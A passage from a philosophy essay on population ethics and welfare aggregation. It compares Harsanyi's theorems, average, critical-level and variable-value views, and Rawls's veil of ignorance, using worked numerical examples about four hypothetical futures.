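The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's sum may not be a sum of welfare. Suppose a life at welfare 25 is exactly as good for Ann as an even chance of 100 or 0. If welfare 0 has a utility of 0 and welfare 100 has a utility of 10, then welfare 25 has a utility of 5, so utility is the square root of welfare at each of these levels. Suppose the same is true of Ben, and compare (25, 25) with (100, 0). With equal weights, both outcomes have a total utility of 10, so they are equally good by Harsanyi's theorem, although the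 first contains 50 units of welfare and the second 100. Someone could therefore accept every premise of the theorem and still reject the total view.

Mongin and Pivato make a similar point about money. If someone prefers $500 to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, the utility gap between $0 and $500 must be larger than the gap between $500 and $1,000. This preference shows the person's attitude to a gamble, but it doesn't follow that the first $500 would do them more good than the second. Weymark's (1991) survey, *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, described the results as "weighted utilitarian" rules and helped to persuade many welfare economists that Sen was right. Mongin and Pivato are more cautious, noting that Sen's argument shows only that utility might differ from welfare, and that further axioms could connect the two.

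Harsanyi replied that people who add up utilities but refuse to call them welfare are just disguising their utilitarianism. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, thinks he misunderstood Sen's point but had some excuse. Before decision theory, people could say that one life was better for someone than another, but in her view they had no settled meaning for the claim that one improvement was twice as large as another. Several measures fitted the word "well-being" equally well, and Harsanyi chose one. On this account, 0, 5 and 10 measure Ann's welfare as well as 0, 25 and 100 do, and there was never a more exact utilitarianism for Harsanyi to prove. Greaves does accept the separate objection about unequal weights.

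This seems a good answer to the complaint that Harsanyi misused the word "utilitarianism". It also makes the total view less definite, because adding up plain figures and adding up their square roots may produce the same ranking under different measures of welfare. But the premises still rule out believing both that a gamble is good for a person in proportion to its expected welfare and that gains matter more when they go to people who are badly off. Mongin and Pivato give a case where these beliefs conflict. In one prospect, a fair coin determines which of two people gets 81 and which gets 9. In the other, the coin determines who gets 64 and who gets 25.

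| Prospect | Expected welfare for each person | Sum of square roots, however the coin lands |
|---|---|---|
| 81 and 9 | 45 | 12 |
| 64 and 25 | 44.5 | 13 |

The wider gap is better for both people in advance, but the narrower gap is better however the coin lands. Some philosophers respond by keeping the Pareto principle for outcomes and rejecting it for prospects. They must then sometimes choose a gamble that is worse for everyone in advance, which counts against their view. They can reply that we already know one person will end up at 9, and that learning who it is gives us no new reason to care.

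### Diamond's coin

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to a different premise. Suppose a single good cannot be divided and is worth 1 to whichever of Ann and Ben receives it. We could give it to Ann, or toss a coin for it. The table adds a third prospect, which the economist Roger Myerson later used, where either both get a good or neither does.

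| Prospect | Heads (Ann, Ben) | Tails (Ann, Ben) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Toss for it | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Both or neither | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 |

With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum makes giving the good to Ann, giving it to Ben and tossing a coin for it equally good. Diamond thought the toss was better than giving the good to Ann, because it gives Ben a "fair shake". His view conflicts with the premise that the overall ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. By anonymity, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good, and by independence, a gamble between two equally good outcomes is as good as either. His view is compatible with the Pareto principle, since the toss is better for Ben and worse for Ann. Diamond concluded that expected utility theory should not apply to the overall ranking. Weakening the theory slightly won't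 help him, because anonymity and the much milder rule of statewise dominance together also make the toss and the gift equally good. Under statewise dominance, one prospect is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every possible case.

Harsanyi answered that Ann and Ben had already taken part in a "great lottery of life" over who would be born as whom, so the toss adds nothing. Mongin and Pivato think critics can resist this reply by applying different principles to lotteries over who someone is and lotteries over what someone gets. An actual chance does seem more valuable to Ben than an imagined chance of having been Ann.

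Diamond's view faces a more awkward problem after the toss. If the coin lands heads, we can give the good to Ann or toss again. If tossing is always better than giving it to her, we should toss again, and nobody ever gets the good. Diamond can naturally reply that Ben has already had his chance. But then it matters how Ann came to have the good, and the welfare levels (1, 0) don't show this. If a fair chance makes Ben's life go better, his welfare should be above 0 when he loses, and the sum will then favour tossing. If it doesn't, Diamond's objection is really to welfarism. One could also hold that we ought to toss the coin even though the result is no better.

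### Populations of different sizes

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the same people exist whatever happens, so it cannot rank Vast against the other futures. The obvious way to extend it is to ask whether a prospect is good for someone who might never exist, but then we have to compare that person's existence with their non-existence. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, avoid this comparison by applying their principle about individuals only to people who are certain to exist. They start from a number of equally likely cases and assume six principles:

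- Completeness for Sure Prospects: we can rank any two certain outcomes, even if their populations differ in size.
- Anonymity for Sure Outcomes: certain outcomes with the same pattern of welfare are equally good, whoever the people are.
- Same-Population Continuity: tiny changes in a fixed population's welfare never cause sudden jumps in the ranking of certain outcomes.
- Minimal Critical Level: for at least one population, adding a person at some welfare level of 0 or more makes things neither better nor worse.
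- Social Statewise Dominance: a prospect is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case, and better if it also turns out better in some case.
- Stochastic Dominance for Sure Individuals: a prospect is better if it gives someone certain to exist better chances, gives nobody else certain to exist worse chances, and leaves everyone else unaffected.

One prospect offers "better chances" than another, in the sense used here, if everyone certain to exist does at least as well in every case and someone does better in some case. Before comparing, we may rearrange the cases in one prospect, as long as we use the same rearrangement for all these people. We need not assume anything about anyone's attitude to risk.

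Their own example shows what this principle excludes. Ann exists only in case 1, while Ben exists in both.

| Prospect | Case 1 | Case 2 | Expected average | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | Ann 1, Ben 1 | Ben 7 | 4 | 4.5 |
| G | Ann 1, Ben 9 | Ben 1 | 3 | 5.5 |

Ann's situation is the same in both prospects. Ben has an even chance of 1 or 7 in F and of 1 or 9 in G, so G is better. Someone who maximises expected average welfare must prefer F, because Ben's 9 in G is averaged with Ann's 1, whereas his 7 in F is the whole average. That preference is hard to defend, since the choice affects only Ben and his chances are better in G. The average view satisfies the other five principles, so an averagist must reject Stochastic Dominance for Sure Individuals.

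Egalitarians may reject it too, because F avoids any chance of leaving Ben at 9 and Ann at 1. Their best case is Myerson's example, in which a coin toss decides either which of Ann and Ben gets a good or whether both of them get one or neither does. Each has an even chance of a good either way, but many egalitarians prefer both or neither, because neither person can end up worse off than the other. This is the comparison between Together and Apart again, and Harsanyi's Pareto principle implies that the two prospects are equally good. The new principle does not, because turning one prospect into the other means swapping Ben's results between heads and tails while leaving Ann's alone. An egalitarian can therefore accept the new principle and still prefer both or neither.

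Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, present this as a way to avoid prominent egalitarian objections. Each principle avoids these objections on its own, but, as they acknowledge, all six together still imply that the two prospects are equally good. An egalitarian who disagrees has to give up at least one principle. Someone who wants to avoid unequal outcomes will most naturally give up Stochastic Dominance for Sure Individuals, while someone who shares Diamond's concern for fair chances has to give up Social Statewise Dominance or anonymity.

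Other critics may reject completeness because they think some populations of different sizes cannot be compared. Gustafsson and colleagues reply that we then couldn't say that limiting climate change is better than allowing large temperature increases, since different people would exist. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks such populations are never comparable, but a weaker one to someone who thinks they are incomparable only in close or unusual cases.

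The proof has two stages. Gustafsson and colleagues first show that the ranking of certain outcomes must be a sum, with some welfare level c at which an extra person adds nothing. They then extend the sum to risk. Suppose there are two cases, with different people in each. We can add the people from case 2 to case 1 at level c, which changes nothing. Those people now exist for certain, so we can swap their welfare between the cases, which leaves them with c in case 2. Everything of value is now in case 1, where we already know how to add. The resulting formula for the value of an outcome is

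value = [φ(u₁) − φ(c)] + … + [φ(uₙ) − φ(c)]

Each u is one person's welfare, and φ is a function that rises with welfare but need not rise in a straight line. We rank prospects by the expected value of this sum. The total view is the special case where φ(u) = u and c = 0, and the six principles do not single it out. Other choices give very different scores to the four futures, shown here in billions:

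| Version | Fallback | Shared | Concentrated | Vast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain welfare, c = 0 | 26 | 90 | 130 | 1,048 |
| Plain welfare, c = 1 | 15 | 79 | 119 | 37 |
| Square roots, c = 0 | 16.6 | 31.4 | 27.3 | 1,022.8 |
| Square roots, c = 1 | 5.6 | 20.4 | 16.3 | 11.8 |

Vast, Concentrated and Shared each come first in at least one row. With plain welfare, Vast leads only if c is below about 0.92, so the ranking depends heavily on whether adding a life at welfare 1 counts as an improvement. Fallback can never come first, because Shared contains the same people and is better for all of them.

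## The average view and views between average and total

On the average view, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare divided by the number of people:

V(O) = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) ÷ n

If two outcomes contain equally many people, the average and total views rank them the same way, because dividing both totals by the same number doesn't change their order. The views can disagree when the numbers differ. The total view counts an extra life as an improvement if it is worth living, whereas the average view requires it to be better than the average of the other lives.

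Few people have accepted the average view since Sidgwick rejected it. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) name three who have in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*: the ecologist Garrett Hardin, Harsanyi, and Pressman, who defended it in *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* (2015). They add that one can also read Mill this way, though the text isn't conclusive. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is consistent with the average view, since it only covers comparisons between outcomes in which the same people exist.

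The average view's best feature is that it never accepts lower quality of life in return for larger numbers. Tarsney and Thomas imagine 10 billion people at welfare 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or leave them as they are and create some new people at 1.5. On the total view, creating new people is better if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. On the average view, it is never better, because the average stays below 1.5 however many we create. Grill (2023) adds in *The Sum of Averages* that a huge total might belong to a flourishing population or to a vast one whose members have lives barely worth living, but if the average is very high, many people must be living very well.

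Unlike the total view, the average view doesn't need a meaningful zero point for welfare, because adding the same amount to everyone's welfare figure never changes which of two populations has the higher average. Someone who can't say exactly where a life stops being worth living can still use the average view.

The average view scores Concentrated at 11.8, Shared at 8.2, Fallback at 2.4 and Vast at 1.04. Concentrated comes first because averaging is no more sensitive to inequality than adding is. Surprisingly, Vast comes last, even though each of the 11 billion people who exist in all four futures is better off in Vast than in Fallback, and the trillion additional people have lives worth living. The average view would also rank a world containing a single person at welfare 11.9 above all four futures.

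### Averaging over lives or over moments

To average happiness over the whole of human history, we have to combine it across people and across time. Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, points out that the order doesn't matter if we add across both people and time, but it does if we average across at least one of them, which gives six different theories. His examples use extremely happy people to show how much four of these theories differ, on a scale where the most happiness anyone has today is about 10 units a year, or 1,000 in a lifetime.

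| Method | An unwelcome result |
|---|---|
| Add up the happiness in each life, then average the lives | Past lives contained 100,000 units and future lives would contain 90,000, so it is better if humanity dies out |
| Average the people alive at each moment, then add up the moments | Almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units a year but one man enjoys 900, so it is better if he dies now |
| Average each life over its length, then average the lives | A man who has enjoyed 1,000 units a year would enjoy 900 from now on, so it is better if he dies now |
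| Average the people alive at each moment, then average the moments | Everyone so far has enjoyed 1,000 units a year and future people would enjoy 900, so it is better if humanity dies out |

The other two theories add across people and average across time, and Hurka thinks they are probably the worst of the six.

Writers often object that the average view implies that we should kill people who are less happy than average. That doesn't follow if we add up the happiness in each life before averaging. If the man with 900 units a year died now, his life would still count but would contain less happiness, so the average would fall. Hurka, quoted in *Killing and Average Utility* (2010), also replies that no one should expect principles about the value of populations to be the whole of morality, and that we need separate constraints against taking lives. Such constraints explain why killing the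 man would be wrong, but they don't answer the objection that the average view would make it good news if he died in his sleep, so averaging over whole lives is the better answer.

Most writers on population ethics already measure welfare over whole lives, and Tarsney and Thomas consider this version of the average view the most plausible. Hurka's more theoretical objection is that adding welfare across time but averaging it across people seems arbitrary unless there is some relevant difference between the two, and he doesn't see what it could be. Adding within lives also means that a long enough life of faint pleasure, like that of the long-lived oyster, is better than any excellent life of ordinary length.

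### Adding bad lives

Suppose the only person who ever lives is in torment, with a welfare level of −100. We could make that person's life slightly worse, at −101, and create 99 other people at −99. The average would rise from −100 to −99.02, so the average view implies that this change is an improvement. But it is hard to see what could be good about the change, since it is bad for the one person who exists either way and creates 99 people whose lives are almost as terrible.

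The average view can also favour creating bad lives when everyone else is doing well. Take 100 people at welfare 10 and compare two additions:

- One person at −10 reduces the average to 9.8.
- A hundred people at 8 reduce it to 9.

On the average view, it is better to add the person whose life is bad. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius gave the name "Sadistic Conclusion" to this kind of result, in which adding people with negative welfare is sometimes better than adding people with positive welfare. In Vast too, replacing the trillion newcomers at welfare 1 with 3 billion people at −10 would raise the average from 1.04 to 1.29.

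An averagist could say that both additions make the outcome worse and that the bad life makes it worse by less, but this assumes that adding a hundred very good lives makes an outcome worse. In *Population axiology*, Greaves asks how an outcome can get worse when the only change is the addition of people who are, if anything, glad to be alive and who hurt nobody. According to the Mere Addition Principle, such an addition never makes things worse. Greaves says that many people are willing to give up this principle after reflection. The Sadistic Conclusion is much harder to accept, because it favours adding lives that are bad for the people who live them.

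### The ancient Egyptians

If the average includes everyone who ever lives, then whether a birth today is good depends partly on the welfare of people who died thousands of years ago. Parfit made this point with the example of the ancient Egyptians. Suppose 100 people live today at welfare 10, 100 people lived in the past at 5, and a couple could have a child whose welfare would be 8. The average so far is 7.5, so the child would raise it. If archaeologists then discover that the past people had 7 each, the average so far is 8.5 and the child would lower it, even though nothing about the child or anyone else alive has changed.

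The average view gives this result because it violates separability, the condition that how two outcomes compare doesn't depend on people whom the choice leaves unaffected. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Intertemporal Social Evaluation*, show that treating the dead as irrelevant while still counting unaffected living people is an unstable position. They prove that, for a fixed population, if a comparison doesn't depend on the welfare of people whose lives are already over, and continuity, anonymity and a Pareto principle also hold, then it doesn't depend on the welfare of anyone unaffected, alive or dead. Roughly, this is because if it makes no difference when a life takes place, we can imagine moving any unaffected person's life into the past.

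Grill responds by dropping the single average for all of history. He would group people by the year of their birth, find the average lifetime welfare for each year, and add up the averages:

V(O) = a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …

Here each a is the average for the people born in one year. The Egyptians no longer affect the value of a birth today. Humanity's survival also has value because each further generation with good lives adds to the sum.

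He counts each life only in the year it starts, and one of his examples shows why. Two people are born together. One lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90. The other can live to 80 with a welfare of 50, or die at 70 with a welfare of 48. If we counted each life in every year it lasted, the value would be 5,600 if the second person lives to 80 and 5,730 if they die at 70, because the worse life would stop pulling down the average ten years earlier. Counting by year of birth gives 70 and 69, so the longer life is better.

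Grill admits that the sum of averages leaves a good deal unsolved. A person's contribution still depends on how well their contemporaries do, and he finds it implausible that his own life has less value the more happy brothers he has. He is less troubled about future people. If we set up a trust fund for someone born in 2207, and then learn that twice as many people will be alive then as we expected, he doesn't mind saying that the benefit is worth half as much.

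The sum of averages also breaks anonymity. If one person is born this year and 99 next year, raising the first person's welfare from 5 to 10 outweighs lowering the welfare of the other 99 from 5 to 2. A very long history of lives barely worth living can rank above a shorter history of excellent ones, which Grill regards as a consequence of valuing survival.

### Critical-level views

Someone who wants to keep separability and still avoid the Repugnant Conclusion can subtract a fixed amount for each person:

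V(O) = (u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c)

The critical level c is the welfare at which an extra life makes an outcome neither better nor worse. On the average view, this level is the average welfare of the people already counted, so it changes as that average changes. Blackorby and colleagues defend a fixed level above zero, and Broome has developed a related view.

Separability explains why the level has to be fixed. Suppose that adding a person at welfare c to some population A makes the outcome neither better nor worse, and take any other population B. Adding the person is still neutral if A and B exist together, because B is unaffected. A is unaffected too, so we can ignore it, and adding the person to B alone is also neutral. The same c therefore applies to every population. Blackorby and colleagues show that if we also assume anonymity, continuity and the Pareto principle, the ranking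 must have the form that the argument from risk led to, in which we may first transform everyone's welfare by a rising function φ. The formula above is the case where φ leaves welfare unchanged.

With a critical level of 2, the four futures score as follows, in billions:

| Future | Total welfare | 2 × number of people | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 130 | 22 | 108 |
| Shared | 90 | 22 | 68 |
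| Fallback | 26 | 22 | 4 |
| Vast | 1,048 | 2,022 | −974 |

This is the same order as on the average view, but for different reasons. The newcomers make Vast worse because their welfare is below the critical level of 2, and they would make it worse by the same amount if everyone else were miserable. A critical-level view therefore avoids the Egyptology objection. It also never treats adding tormented people as an improvement, since each of them contributes a negative amount.

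The critical-level view doesn't avoid the Sadistic Conclusion. If the critical level c is 2, adding 13 people at welfare 1 lowers the outcome's value by 13, while adding one person at −10 lowers it by 12. On this view, then, adding the one bad life is better than adding the 13 good ones. Any positive critical level leads to cases like this, because lives between 0 and c are good for the people who live them but make the outcome worse.

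Greaves describes a dilemma about where to set the level. If it is low, something close to the Repugnant Conclusion returns. With c at 2, for example, seven trillion people at welfare 2.01 are better than Shared. If c is high enough for lives just above it to be clearly good, the view gives negative value to many lives that seem well worth living. With c at 7, Fallback scores −51 billion, which is worse than a world with no people, although everyone in Fallback has a life worth living. Blackorby and colleagues accept some implication of this kind because they consider the Repugnant Conclusion unacceptable. A modest positive level seems the most defensible choice, but the argument from separability does not determine what it should be.

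### Variable-value views

Many people think it matters more to add people when there are few. If only ten people would ever live, an eleventh good life seems a significant gain, but it seems less significant after 100 billion. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, proposed principles that capture this thought, and Ng worked out a version that also covers populations with unequal welfare:

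V(O) = average welfare × g(n)

The function g rises with the number of people, but by less and less, and never passes a fixed ceiling. It is nearly linear for small populations, where the view behaves like the total view, and nearly flat for very large ones, where it behaves like the average view. The ceiling also blocks the Repugnant Conclusion, because the value of a population whose members all have some tiny level of welfare can never exceed that level multiplied by the ceiling.

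A simple choice is g(n) = n ÷ (n + K), where K is the population at which g reaches half its ceiling. The value of an outcome is then its total welfare divided by n + K. The ranking of the four futures depends on K:

| Future | K = 10 billion | K = 1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 6.19 | 0.13 |
| Shared | 4.29 | 0.09 |
| Fallback | 1.24 | 0.03 |
| Vast | 1.03 | 0.52 |

Vast ranks last in one column and first in the other, and it overtakes Concentrated once K exceeds about 131 billion. The assumption that extra lives have diminishing value is therefore not enough to determine whether Vast is a good future.

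In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) try to narrow the choice by combining realistic assumptions about how many people live across all of time, and how well, with a very weak form of the Mere Addition Principle. They find that two leading variable-value views then become nearly the same as the total view. For example, under the simple formula, if 100 billion people live at welfare 10 and adding one more person at welfare 1 is an improvement, K must be above 900 billion. But if K is 1,000 billion, 10 billion people at welfare 100 are worse than any population of more than 100 trillion at welfare 1. The view then offers little to someone who rejected the total view only because of the Repugnant Conclusion.

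If K is small, the problems of the average view return. Variable-value views violate separability, so the Egyptians still affect the value of a birth. In a large enough population of tormented people, adding others who are slightly less tormented can count as an improvement. The Sadistic Conclusion is even harder to avoid. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2021) proves that it follows from a wide class of views that avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, including average, critical-level and variable-value views. The proof also assumes, roughly, that if we keep adding people at a single level of welfare, inequalities in the original group eventually stop mattering.

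One view, Geometrism, avoids these problems by violating that condition. *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* (Sider 1991) uses it to argue that some compromises between the total and average views can survive the mere-addition objection. As Greaves describes it, Geometrism ranks people with positive welfare from best off to worst off, counts the first person's welfare in full, and divides each later person's welfare by a further factor r, which is greater than 1. It does the same for people with negative welfare, ranked from worst off to best off. Adding a good life always makes the outcome slightly better and adding a bad one always makes it worse, so the view avoids the Sadistic Conclusion and satisfies Mere Addition. It also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because the summed value of any number of people at a given tiny level of welfare stays below a fixed limit.

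A drawback of Geometrism is that it favours people who are already well off. Suppose r is 2, Jim has 100 and Bob has 20. The outcome scores 100 + 10 = 110. If both had 65 instead, they would have more welfare in total and share it equally, but the score would be only 65 + 32.5 = 97.5. Sider offered Geometrism only as a counterexample to the claim that no such view could satisfy Mere Addition, and did not recommend it as a way to rank outcomes.

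## The veil of ignorance

One way to argue for the average view is to imagine choosing a future to live in without knowing who in it we will be. Rawls called this lack of knowledge a veil of ignorance. Even a completely selfish chooser behind the veil has to take every position seriously, because any of them could turn out to be theirs. Harsanyi thought such a chooser would pick the future with the highest average welfare, while Rawls thought they would protect whoever is worst off. They disagreed largely because Rawls's choosers know less than Harsanyi's.

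### Harsanyi's equal chance

In 1953, Harsanyi imagined an observer who ranks social arrangements as if he had an equal chance of being each member of society. Whoever he becomes, he will have that person's preferences as well as their circumstances. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, note that the economist William Vickrey had suggested a similar idea in 1945, without Harsanyi's knowledge, but did not work it out in detail. Harsanyi's result, the impartial observer theorem, has four premises:

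- Each person's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The observer's ranking satisfies them too, and it covers gambles over who he will be as well as over what will happen.
- If the observer were certain to be a particular person, he would rank gambles exactly as that person does. Harsanyi called this the principle of acceptance.
- The observer has an equal chance of being each person.

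The observer must then rank arrangements by

value of x = [U(1, x) + U(2, x) + … + U(n, x)] ÷ n

where n is the number of people and U(i, x) is the observer's utility for being person i in arrangement x. Harsanyi took this number to be person i's own utility. As Fleurbaey and colleagues point out, he kept the number of people fixed, so his argument cannot distinguish the average view from the total view.

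If these utilities measure welfare, the observer ranks the four futures as the average view does and chooses Concentrated, where he has one chance in 11 of being a powerful agent. Sen and Weymark's objection to the aggregation theorem also applies to this assumption. If everyone is instead cautious about risk, so that utility is the square root of welfare, the observer prefers Shared, where his expected utility is 2.86, compared with 2.48 in Concentrated.

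### Comparing one life with another

Like the aggregation theorem, an equal chance of being anyone does not guarantee everyone equal weight, as Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2004) show in *Impartiality, Solidarity, and Priority in the Theory of Justice*. The principle of acceptance determines how the observer ranks gambles when he is sure to be Ann, and how he ranks them when he is sure to be Ben. Neither ranking determines whether he would rather be Ann with $1,000 or Ben with $3,000. The premises therefore allow him to maximise any positively weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities.

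Moreno-Ternero and Roemer fill this gap by assuming that there are facts about who is better off than whom, and that the observer always prefers to be whoever is better off. This determines the observer's preferences only if everyone has the same attitude to risks with their own welfare. Suppose Ann thinks a welfare of 4 is as good as an even chance of 0 or 10, while Ben, who is less averse to risk, thinks a welfare of 5 is as good as that gamble. The observer should be indifferent between being Ann with the gamble and being Ben with it, since both offer the same chances of the same welfare. By the principle of acceptance, he must then be indifferent between being Ann at 4 and being Ben at 5, even though Ben is better off.

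Even when everyone has the same attitude to risk, the observer can favour people who are already better off. Suppose Ann and Ben have $10 to divide. Ann gets 1 unit of welfare from each dollar, Ben gets 2, and neither is cautious about risks to welfare. Equal shares would leave Ann at 5 and Ben at 10, so the observer would expect 7.5. Giving Ben everything would leave Ann at 0 and Ben at 20, so the observer would expect 10 and choose that division. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer conclude that anyone who thinks justice gives priority to the worse off must add another principle to impartiality.

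Mongin (2001), in *The impartial observer theorem of social ethics*, questions whether different observers would agree. One might prefer to be a contented farmer with the farmer's tastes, and another an anxious poet with the poet's tastes. Both can accept how the farmer and the poet each rank their own prospects, because those rankings don't compare the two lives. Each observer then arrives at a sum, but the sums differ. Harsanyi hoped that psychological laws would remove the disagreement, because observers who understood all the causes of people's tastes would compare lives in the same way. Mongin argues that understanding the same causes doesn't prove that observers would have the same preferences, and it does seem possible to know exactly why someone became a poet and still not want to be one.

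Mongin also criticises the assumption that the observer has an equal chance of being each person. If observers assign their own probabilities instead, we again get a weighted sum, but the weights vary from one observer to the next. This can change the ranking of the four futures. With equal chances, the observer has a 9.1 per cent chance of being a powerful agent, but he would prefer Shared to Concentrated if he put that chance below about 5.3 per cent. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that the equal chance represents impartiality rather than a guess about who one will be. This is a good reply, but it means that the equal weights come from a moral assumption, with no support from the theory of rational choice.

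### Rawls's original position

Rawls designed his version, the original position, for choosing principles of justice. The parties represent free and equal citizens and must agree on principles for society's basic institutions, such as the constitution, the economy and the family. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they choose from a list of the main conceptions of justice in the history of political philosophy. They know general facts about psychology and economics, but not their own race, gender, class, talents, religion or values. Otherwise, powerful people could hold out for terms that favoured them.

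Ronald Dworkin objected that hypothetical agreements, unlike actual ones, create no obligations. But Rawls did not mean the agreement in the original position to create any. He used the original position to work out what follows from convictions we already have, such as that a person's race is no reason to give them fewer rights. Fleurbaey and colleagues report Brian Barry's observation that a single person behind the veil would choose the same way as several parties, because the parties all have the same information and aims.

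Rawls's parties also cannot assign probabilities to the positions they might end up in. He thought this made maximin reasonable when combined with two other features of the choice: the parties care little about gains above a decent minimum, and some alternatives could leave them in positions nobody could accept, such as slavery. They are also committing themselves for life, so they should not agree to a gamble unless they could live with losing it.

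Harsanyi thought maximin was absurd as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. It would require someone in New York with a tedious, badly paid job to turn down an excellent one in Chicago, because the flight there might crash. Rawls replied that he recommended the rule only for the unusual choice his parties face. This answers the example, but Rawls still has to explain why the parties should lack probabilities. Giving them an equal chance of being anyone already prevents them from favouring themselves, so impartiality alone gives no reason for the thicker veil.

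Harsanyi also argued that giving absolute priority to the worst-off group, as maximin does, could lead to redistribution so extreme that it might provoke a civil war. Fleurbaey and colleagues reply that economists have often used maximin to design tax systems without extreme results. If very high taxes discourage people from working, there is less to redistribute, so maximin itself recommends lower taxes. They add that other policies could still have extreme consequences.

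### Maximin and the four futures

If we apply maximin directly to welfare, each future's score is the welfare of its worst-off individual. Shared scores 8, Concentrated 3, Fallback 2 and Vast 1, so Shared comes first. Vast comes last, as it does on the average view. Shared would still rank above Concentrated even if each powerful agent in Concentrated had a welfare of a million.

Rawls himself applied maximin to primary goods rather than to welfare. Primary goods are useful to people whatever they want from life, and include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. He thought a liberal society should give its members fair shares of these goods and leave them to decide what makes a life good, so it should not compare how successful their lives are. He ranked equal basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, and only then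 the rule that inequalities should benefit the worst-off group.

What we measure matters a lot when some individuals are easier to benefit than others. Suppose a human and a powerful agent have 60 units of income to divide, and each unit gives the human 1 unit of welfare or the agent 5.

| Rule | Human's income | Agent's income | Human's welfare | Agent's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin on welfare | 50 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
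| Maximin on income | 30 | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| Greatest sum of welfare | 0 | 60 | 0 | 300 |

We can't say how Rawls's principles would rank the four futures, because the figures for them describe only welfare. The humans in Concentrated, for example, might have the same legal rights as the powerful agents, or none at all.

### People who may never exist

Harsanyi and Rawls both began with a society whose membership was fixed. When the number of people differs between options, we also have to decide which positions the chooser might occupy. The table shows the chooser's expected welfare under three answers, with non-existence counted as 0.

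| Future | One of the people in that future | One of the 11 billion who exist in all four | One of 1,011 billion possible people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.03 |
| Shared | 8.2 | 8.2 | 0.09 |
| Concentrated | 11.8 | 11.8 | 0.13 |
| Vast | 1.04 | 4.4 | 1.04 |

A chooser who is certain to exist whichever future comes about ranks the futures as the average view does. If the chooser is one of the 11 billion people who exist in every future, the newcomers in Vast don't count, and Vast moves up to third place. If the chooser could be any of the 1,011 billion possible people, Vast comes first. Each score in the last column is a future's total welfare divided by 1,011 billion, so the ranking is the same as on the total view.

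That ranking depends on how good non-existence is for the chooser. If we count it as 1 instead of 0, Concentrated scores 1.12, Shared 1.08, Vast 1.04 and Fallback 1.01. Giving non-existence a value of c produces the same ranking as the critical-level view with a critical level of c. Since a neutral life has a welfare of 0, 0 is the natural value for non-existence, if it can have one at all.

Maximin's ranking changes even more. In Fallback, Shared and Concentrated, the chooser might be one of the trillion people who never exist, so the worst position is 0. In Vast, everyone on the list exists, and the worst position is 1. Vast therefore moves from last to first. If we then add one more possible person, who exists in none of the four futures, all four futures score 0.

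Parfit saw problems with both excluding and including possible people. In *Reasons and Persons*, he pointed out that a principle may affect how many people ever live. He thought that choosing such a principle on the assumption that we will certainly exist is like choosing a principle that disadvantages women on the assumption that we will be men. But he also thought it made no sense to assume that we might never exist, because we can imagine a history in which we were never born but can't suppose that this might turn out to be the actual one. Rawls refused to treat the original position as a meeting of everyone who might ever live because he thought this stretched the imagination too far.

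We used the veil to find out what a selfish chooser would want. If we treat the 1,011 billion places as just an accounting device, and ignore what it would be like to occupy an empty one, the arithmetic still works but no longer serves that purpose. The comparison with women is a strong reason not to assume that one will exist, but it doesn't show that never existing is a loss for anyone. Choosing where to put non-existence on the scale therefore settles much of the dispute between the average and total views before we can use the veil.

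Including every possible person also requires a finite list, because no lottery can give infinitely many people the same positive chance. One remedy is to give later generations a smaller chance, in proportion to the probability that humanity survives until they are born. Everyone then has an equal chance, given that their generation exists. This works if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite.

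### Saving for later generations

Rawls considered later generations mainly when asking how much each generation should save for the next. Maximin gives a poor answer to this question. Suppose saving would lower the first generation's welfare from 5 to 4 and raise every later generation's from 5 to 8. Maximin forbids this, because the first generation would be worse off than anyone would be without the saving. Later generations cannot compensate the first, so nobody would ever begin to save.

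Rawls therefore used a separate rule, the just savings principle. His parties all belong to the same generation but do not know which one. Their ignorance is not enough to make them save, because whatever they choose, earlier generations have already saved or failed to. At first he solved this by assuming that the parties represent family lines and care about their descendants. Later he asked them to choose a savings rule that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. The rule requires saving until a society can maintain just institutions, after which it no longer needs to become richer.

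This prevents a generation from using up what its successors need for a just society. But it covers only what generations leave to one another, not how many people there should be, so a small just society and a vast one could both satisfy it.

### What people choose behind a veil

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested Rawls's prediction with small groups of students. Each group discussed how to distribute income and tried to agree on a principle before anyone learned which income they would get. They could choose the highest average, the highest minimum, or a compromise such as the highest average with a guaranteed floor. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) summarises the result as support for "hybrid" principles that combine a floor with maximisation. If we applied such a principle to welfare in the four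 futures, a floor of 3 would select Concentrated, while a floor of 4 would rule out every future except Shared.

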